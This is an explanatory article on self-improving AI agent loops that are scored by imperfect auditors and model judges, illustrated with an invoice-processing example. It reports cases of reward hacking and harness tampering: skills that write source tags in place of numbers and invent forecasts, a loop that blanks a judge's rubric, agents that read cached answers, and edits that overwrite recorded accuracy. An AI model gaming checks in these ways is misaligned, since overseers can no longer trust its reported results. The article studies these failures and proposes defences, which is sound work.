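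Harness revision did much better in games. On ARC-AGI-3, where agents have to discover the rules of unfamiliar games, Wang and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.8 revise its own memory, skills and tools while playing. It scored 77.5, compared with 43.3 when it refined its play with a fixed harness and the same number of actions. GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 21.1 to 38.2. These figures count the best score from each run. Some of the tools the agents wrote compared successive screens or recorded the routes they had explored. The games give agents frequent, reliable feedback on their progress. An agent working through a folder of invoices gets no such feedback when it approves a wrong payment.

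## Repeated improvement against the same auditor

An auditor accurate enough to compare two versions of an agent once may still fail over fifty rounds of improvement, because each accepted change alters the runs the auditor has to judge.

This can happen even if no change exploits the auditor. Suppose the agent gets 20 of 40 folders wrong and the auditor catches 14 of those failures, so the auditor's false-pass rate is 30%. If the loop repairs exactly those 14, the agent's failures drop from 20 to six, but the auditor passes all six. Its false-pass rate is now 100%, and its verdicts can't guide further repairs.

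The gate also favours changes that exploit the auditor's errors, and the more the loop has exploited them, the less real improvements raise the reported success rate. Suppose the agent succeeds half the time, and the auditor passes 30% of failed runs and rejects 10% of successful ones. Raising the true success rate by 10 points then raises the reported rate by 6 points, while raising the false-pass rate by 10 points raises it by 5. Once the false-pass rate reaches 70%, the same real improvement adds only 2 points, but another 10-point rise in the false-pass rate still adds 5.

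### Measurements from reward models

Researchers first measured this effect when they optimised language models against reward models fitted to human preferences. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model to measure true quality at every stage. As they optimised against an imperfect copy of it, the copy's score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell.

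For reinforcement learning, the gold score follows the curve

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model's size and training data. The curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to its starting value at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$, which is about 2.7 times as far. A developer who optimises that far loses the whole gain, although the score being optimised may still be rising.

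The two scores were related in a similar way when the researchers generated many answers and kept the highest-scoring one, which is close to what a gate does with many edits. A penalty for moving away from the original model didn't measurably help. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same curve for training methods that have no separate reward model. Retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows the decline, but the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that each retraining helps less than the last.

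A harness loop has no obvious equivalent of $d$, so the invoice company can't use this formula to calculate when to stop. It can expect a similar rise and fall, but it would need some trusted labels to see the peak.

### The same effect in model judges

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-4B, write four answers to each school mathematics question and judge them without a reference answer. Zhou then trained the model to write more answers like those it had accepted. After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of the answers to new questions, up from 72%, but only 20% were correct, about the same as before. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, the acceptance rate stayed level, so the judge's verdicts probably caused the rise, rather than the training method.

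A panel of three judges from different model families, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed, still passed 65% of the wrong answers on average. When Zhou trained the model to satisfy the panel, a fourth judge not used in the training also accepted more of the wrong answers, 85% instead of 56%.

Zhou deliberately limited the model's reasoning to keep its accuracy low. The auditor can overstate an agent's success rate by at most the share of runs that fail, so it can overstate a weak agent's rate by more. When the model could reason normally and started at 84% accuracy, the gap after training was only about 9 points. In a repeat with a Gemma model, the judge's pass rate rose misleadingly in only three of five training runs.

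The result most relevant to a harness loop involved no training. A model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems, and Zhou selected the ones the judge preferred. Compared with using a single program, this raised the share the judge passed from about 47% to 88%, but the share that passed hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

The most effective remedy was to make the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's. The judge accepted 72% of wrong answers when told to recompute the result, but only 1.2% when it had to commit to an answer first. An invoice auditor could also work out the payments before reading the agent's file. But this works only if the auditor can do the task and the answers are easy to match. It made a weak judge slightly worse at grading computer programs, because most of the judge's own solutions were wrong. It also wouldn't help if the auditor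 and the agent misread a delivery note in the same way.

### Growing a grader from ten examples

Another response is to improve the auditor along with the agent. Double Ratchet, the system in *Who Grades the Grader?*, does this with ten labelled examples. Zhang and colleagues build its grader from small detectors, each of which checks for one kind of defect and can return no verdict. Some inspect the output, some run it, and some send one narrow question to a language model. The grader combines them with rules such as "fail the output if any of these three finds a defect." For invoices, it might combine a detector for missing delivery notes with one for unused credit notes.

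The method divides the tasks into three sets:

- About 60 to 70 unlabelled tasks, on which the agent practises.
- Ten tasks with reference answers. A language model compares outputs with these answers and labels five as failures and five as successes.
- A locked set of 40 to 48 tasks, which the grader never reads.

In each round, a model writes new detectors for failures that the grader missed and for outputs on which the existing detectors disagree. A new detector must catch at least half of the cases that prompted it and raise no alarm on outputs known to be good. The system then tries different combinations and keeps the one with the highest score:

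$$S = A_{\text{lab}}\,A_{\text{maj}}^{\,w} - \lambda C.$$

Here $A_{\text{lab}}$ is the grader's agreement with the ten labels, $A_{\text{maj}}$ is its agreement with the majority of detectors on unlabelled outputs, and $C$ is the size of the combination. Including $A_{\text{maj}}$ makes it harder for a grader to score well by memorising the ten examples. Suppose one grader matches nine labels and 80% of the majority verdicts, while another matches all ten labels but only 60% of the majority verdicts. Ignoring size, the first scores higher (0.72 to 0.60) when $w = 1$, the setting for programming and database tasks. The second scores higher (0.88 to 0.85) when $w = 0.25$, the setting for report writing.

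The system can't choose a grader that gives no usable verdict on the labelled examples, or one that passes everything, fails everything or declines to judge everything. The chosen grader marks the agent's practice attempts, and a model writes new skills from the failures and their error messages.

Zhang and colleagues compared Double Ratchet with the same skill loop using real tests or, for reports, the best available rubric. Double Ratchet achieved 106% of that loop's gain on Python programming, 110% on database queries and 88% on report writing. They used Claude Opus 4.7 for every role in the loops and ran each experiment three times.

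The percentages compare each loop's best round on the locked tasks, which probably makes the two loops look more alike than they were. Scores varied by about 5 points between rounds by chance. If that variation was independent between rounds, the best of 100 equally good rounds would score about 12 points too high. True gains of 10 and 5 points would then appear as about 22 and 17, so the weaker loop would seem to keep 77% of the stronger loop's gain instead of half. The skill loop also used the locked tasks to decide when to roll back, so they weren't purely for measurement.

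### How skills gamed the report rubric

The report-writing task required a source tag beside each number, and the rubric counted these tags. The first skills raised the rubric score by 0.26 on a 0-to-1 scale, partly by teaching the agent to write tags in place of numbers. At the peak, about 30% of tags had no number beside them. The skills also taught the agent to invent confident forecasts, which satisfied a criterion about style.

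Claude Opus 4.8, which had no role in the loop, compared the new reports with those from before the loop began, seeing each pair in both orders. It preferred the old reports in 88% of decided pairs.

Zhang and colleagues added a detector that flags a tag if a numerical value exists but none appears nearby. They also rewrote the feedback to tell the agent to include both the value and the tag. In the rerun, only about 1% of tags lacked a value, and the rubric score rose to 0.85. Yet the new reports' win rate hardly changed, because the judge objected to the tags themselves, which the task required. Zhang and colleagues then explained the format to the judge and had it compare the same pairs again.

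| Judge's instructions | New reports' win rate before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| General question about quality | 12.2% | 12.6% |
| The same, with the required format explained | 51.5% | 77.0% |

The first alarm was therefore mostly the judge's mistake. With the format explained, the judge rated the unrepaired reports about as good as the old ones. Its criticisms still led to the discovery of a real defect, and removing it probably improved the reports.

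The size of the improvement is less certain. Zhang and colleagues wrote the new instructions after reading the judge's complaints, and the instructions treat tags without values as a defect. The 77% figure therefore partly reflects the removal of defects the repair targeted. The new detector also doesn't check for invented forecasts. Human comparisons of a few dozen pairs would be stronger evidence.

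### Gains without a working grader

To test the two guards, Zhang and colleagues removed them, along with the skill loop's rollback. In all three repetitions on report writing, the system then chose a grader that almost never found a defect. That grader passed 94–100% of practice attempts, compared with 75–83% with the guards. But the agent's scores on the locked tasks rose as much as they had with the guards.

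This weakens the case that Double Ratchet's gains came from good grading, as does the result on the database task. The grader there agreed with the true results only 50% of the time, yet the loop improved as much as the one with real tests. Zhang and colleagues explain that a failed attempt supplies a useful error message even when the pass or fail label is unreliable.

Error messages can't explain all of the improvement, since a grader that passes nearly every report produces few failures to learn from. Practice may help by itself, and the starting prompt was easy to improve. In the report task, most of the improvement came early, from one skill that spelled out formatting requirements the prompt had omitted. Running one loop with random verdicts and another with error messages but no verdicts would help separate these explanations.

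The invoice company could therefore see its agent improve and still have a useless auditor. That might be acceptable while the agent practises on old folders, but not if the company later uses the same auditor to approve payments.

The database task also shows how an auditor can become less accurate as the agent improves. With the first prompt, most failures were queries that didn't run, and the grader's agreement with the true results was 85%. A better prompt removed many of those failures. The remaining queries often ran without an error but returned the wrong values, which the detectors couldn't detect, and agreement fell to 50%.

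### Partial credit for wrong answers

An improvement loop can go wrong when a program does the scoring, just as it can when a language model does. *PhysEvolve* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined a simple form of self-play in which a model generates physical scenes and answers questions about them. A simulator calculates the right answers, but the reward gives partial credit for close ones. The averages below cover 100 rounds.

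| Question | Mean reward | Exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| Predict what happens next | 0.373 | 0% |
| Work out the starting conditions | 0.664 | 6.6% |
| Work out a physical property | 0.787 | 5.4% |

The model often gave default answers. It answered 746 times that an object had started at rest, and it chose the middle value on a scale 145 times.

Partial credit also distorted how the system chose new problems. The system rated each problem with the formula $1 - 2|\bar a - 0.5|$, where $\bar a$ is the model's average score, so problems of medium difficulty rated highest. A problem with an average score of 0.373 rates 0.75 out of 1, which makes it look well suited to training. If the model never answers that problem correctly, it would rate 0 when only exact answers count.

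An exact match is a strict test for continuous quantities, so 0% doesn't prove that the model learned nothing. The misleading reward did little visible harm. Compared with the untrained model, accuracy fell by 0.5 points on one physics benchmark and rose by 1.9 and 0.3 on two others. The full PhysEvolve system rewards only exact answers to multiple-choice questions and also simulates what would happen if an object were absent. It gained 0.6, 0.6 and 2.5 points, so it did worse than the simple version on one of the three benchmarks.

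The invoice company should be similarly careful with partial credit. If the right payment is $900, an agent that ignores a $100 credit note and pays $1,000 would score about 89% for closeness, even though it made the error the company wants to fix.

### When the loop can change its own scorer

Some loops can change the scoring itself. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a loop that revised the instructions for an LLM judge, which rated code from 1 to 5. One revision replaced the whole rubric with placeholder text. The judge then wrote prose without ratings, and the scoring program filled in a default of 3. The expert ratings were closer to 3 than to the judge's usual 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the gate accepted the revision.

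In another case, agents that found cached answers passed all 47 contract tasks, while an agent without the answers passed only 32. Wahi now requires every change to pass fixed checks that a model's approval can't override. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) presents these cases as examples of failure, not as a controlled comparison of methods.

In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) looked for such changes more systematically. They define harness tampering to include changes that make an agent look better without improving it, such as overwriting a recorded accuracy with 1.0, and edits that break rules about access, record-keeping or completeness. They first tested auditors on planted pairs of harmful and harmless edits. GPT-5.6 Luna found 75% of the harmful edits and wrongly flagged 6% of the harmless ones. They then had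 it examine published records from five systems.

| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Average number of findings in the final best agent's history |
|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | – |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 5.2 |
| DGM | 63.1% | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.3 |

In HyperAgents and DGM, some changes from the first ten iterations survived to the end of runs lasting 80 to 100 iterations. The gate kept these changes because it evaluated each new version by its score.

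These percentages can include careless changes to a log as well as deliberate cheating, because the definition doesn't consider intent. False alarms also add up when one iteration contains many edits. If each of ten harmless edits has a 6.3% chance of being flagged, at least one false alarm occurs in 48% of iterations. Ordinary edits may be easier to clear than the planted ones, which the researchers designed to resemble tampering. Even so, the findings are a good reason to keep the gate's code, labels and logs where the loop can't edit them.

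### Updating the auditor safely

A fixed rubric can't guide improvement in anything it leaves out. But *DecoEvo* warns that a revised rubric may simply become easier to satisfy if the loop chooses revisions by the agent's score. Each new version of the auditor therefore needs to pass its own check before it is adopted.

*SearchArt* (2026), from Huawei Cloud's post-training team, describes one for an auditor that looks for reward hacking and unreliable verdicts while a search agent trains. The auditor's instructions are in a skill that the system updates after each experiment. Every update has to pass tests on three sets of runs:

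- A regression set of failures that earlier versions have already resolved.
- An adversarial set of reward-hacking examples written by people or models.
- A control set of normal runs.

The system accepts an update only if the auditor catches at least 95% of hacking cases, wrongly flags fewer than 5% of normal runs, and has a macro F1 above 90%. Performance may fall by at most one percentage point from the last stable version. The three fixed thresholds prevent small losses from accumulating indefinitely over successive updates.

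The invoice company could copy this gate, but it would need enough cases. If its auditor caught 19 of 20 known exploits, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 99%. The company should also keep adding examples from new runs. *SearchArt* doesn't show that the method works without an answer key, because the agent's main training reward uses reference answers.

### Signs that the score and the work have parted

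Several warning signs are visible without a full answer key, but each can also have a harmless explanation.

| Sign | Possible harmless explanation |
|---|---|
| The auditor passes almost every run | The agent has become very good |
| The reported success rate rises, but success on labelled runs doesn't | The labelled sample is too small to show the gain |
| An outside judge prefers the old outputs | The judge doesn't understand the required format |
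| Many outputs contain the same default answer or phrase | The tasks really do have similar answers |
| The loop stops removing skills | The remaining skills are all useful |

The last sign matters because many loops rely on removing harmful skills to keep their libraries from getting worse. *How a Biased Judge Silently Disables Skill Retirement in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that this protection depends on an unbiased measure of which skills help.

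Wahi also plants canary cases, which an honest agent can't pass. For one folder, for example, the invoice company could store a false total that doesn't follow from any of the documents. If the agent produced exactly that total, it would almost certainly have read the stored answers.

The most useful check is to label new runs and measure the auditor's errors again. For example, the accountant could label 60 runs before the loop starts and 60 randomly chosen new runs after ten rounds.

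| | Before | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the auditor passed | 36 (60%) | 48 (80%) |
| Runs that succeeded | 30 (50%) | 32 (53%) |
| Failed runs the auditor passed | 9 of 30 (30%) | 19 of 28 (68%) |

The auditor now overstates success by 27 points, up from 10. That increase could still be due to chance, since its approximate 95% interval runs from −1 to 34 points. The rise in the false-pass rate is much clearer, at 38 points with an interval from 14 to 62. The company should therefore track the false-pass rate as well as the gap between reported and true success.

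Wahi's system raises a warning when the score on training tasks rises but the score on held-out tasks doesn't. If the held-out score is only fluctuating by chance, the warning will appear in at least half of the rounds in which the training score rises. A single warning is therefore a reason to label more runs, but not to stop the loop.

The company should set its stopping rule before the first round. It could pause if the false-pass rate has clearly risen, or if two checks in a row show no gain on newly labelled runs. It should check more often while the agent is weak, when the auditor can overstate success the most. After a pause, the company can return to the last version of the agent whose gain the accountant confirmed. It can then repair the auditor and test it on new runs and the ones it wrongly passed. If the auditor still can't distinguish the remaining failures from successes, the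 company should stop using it to choose changes.
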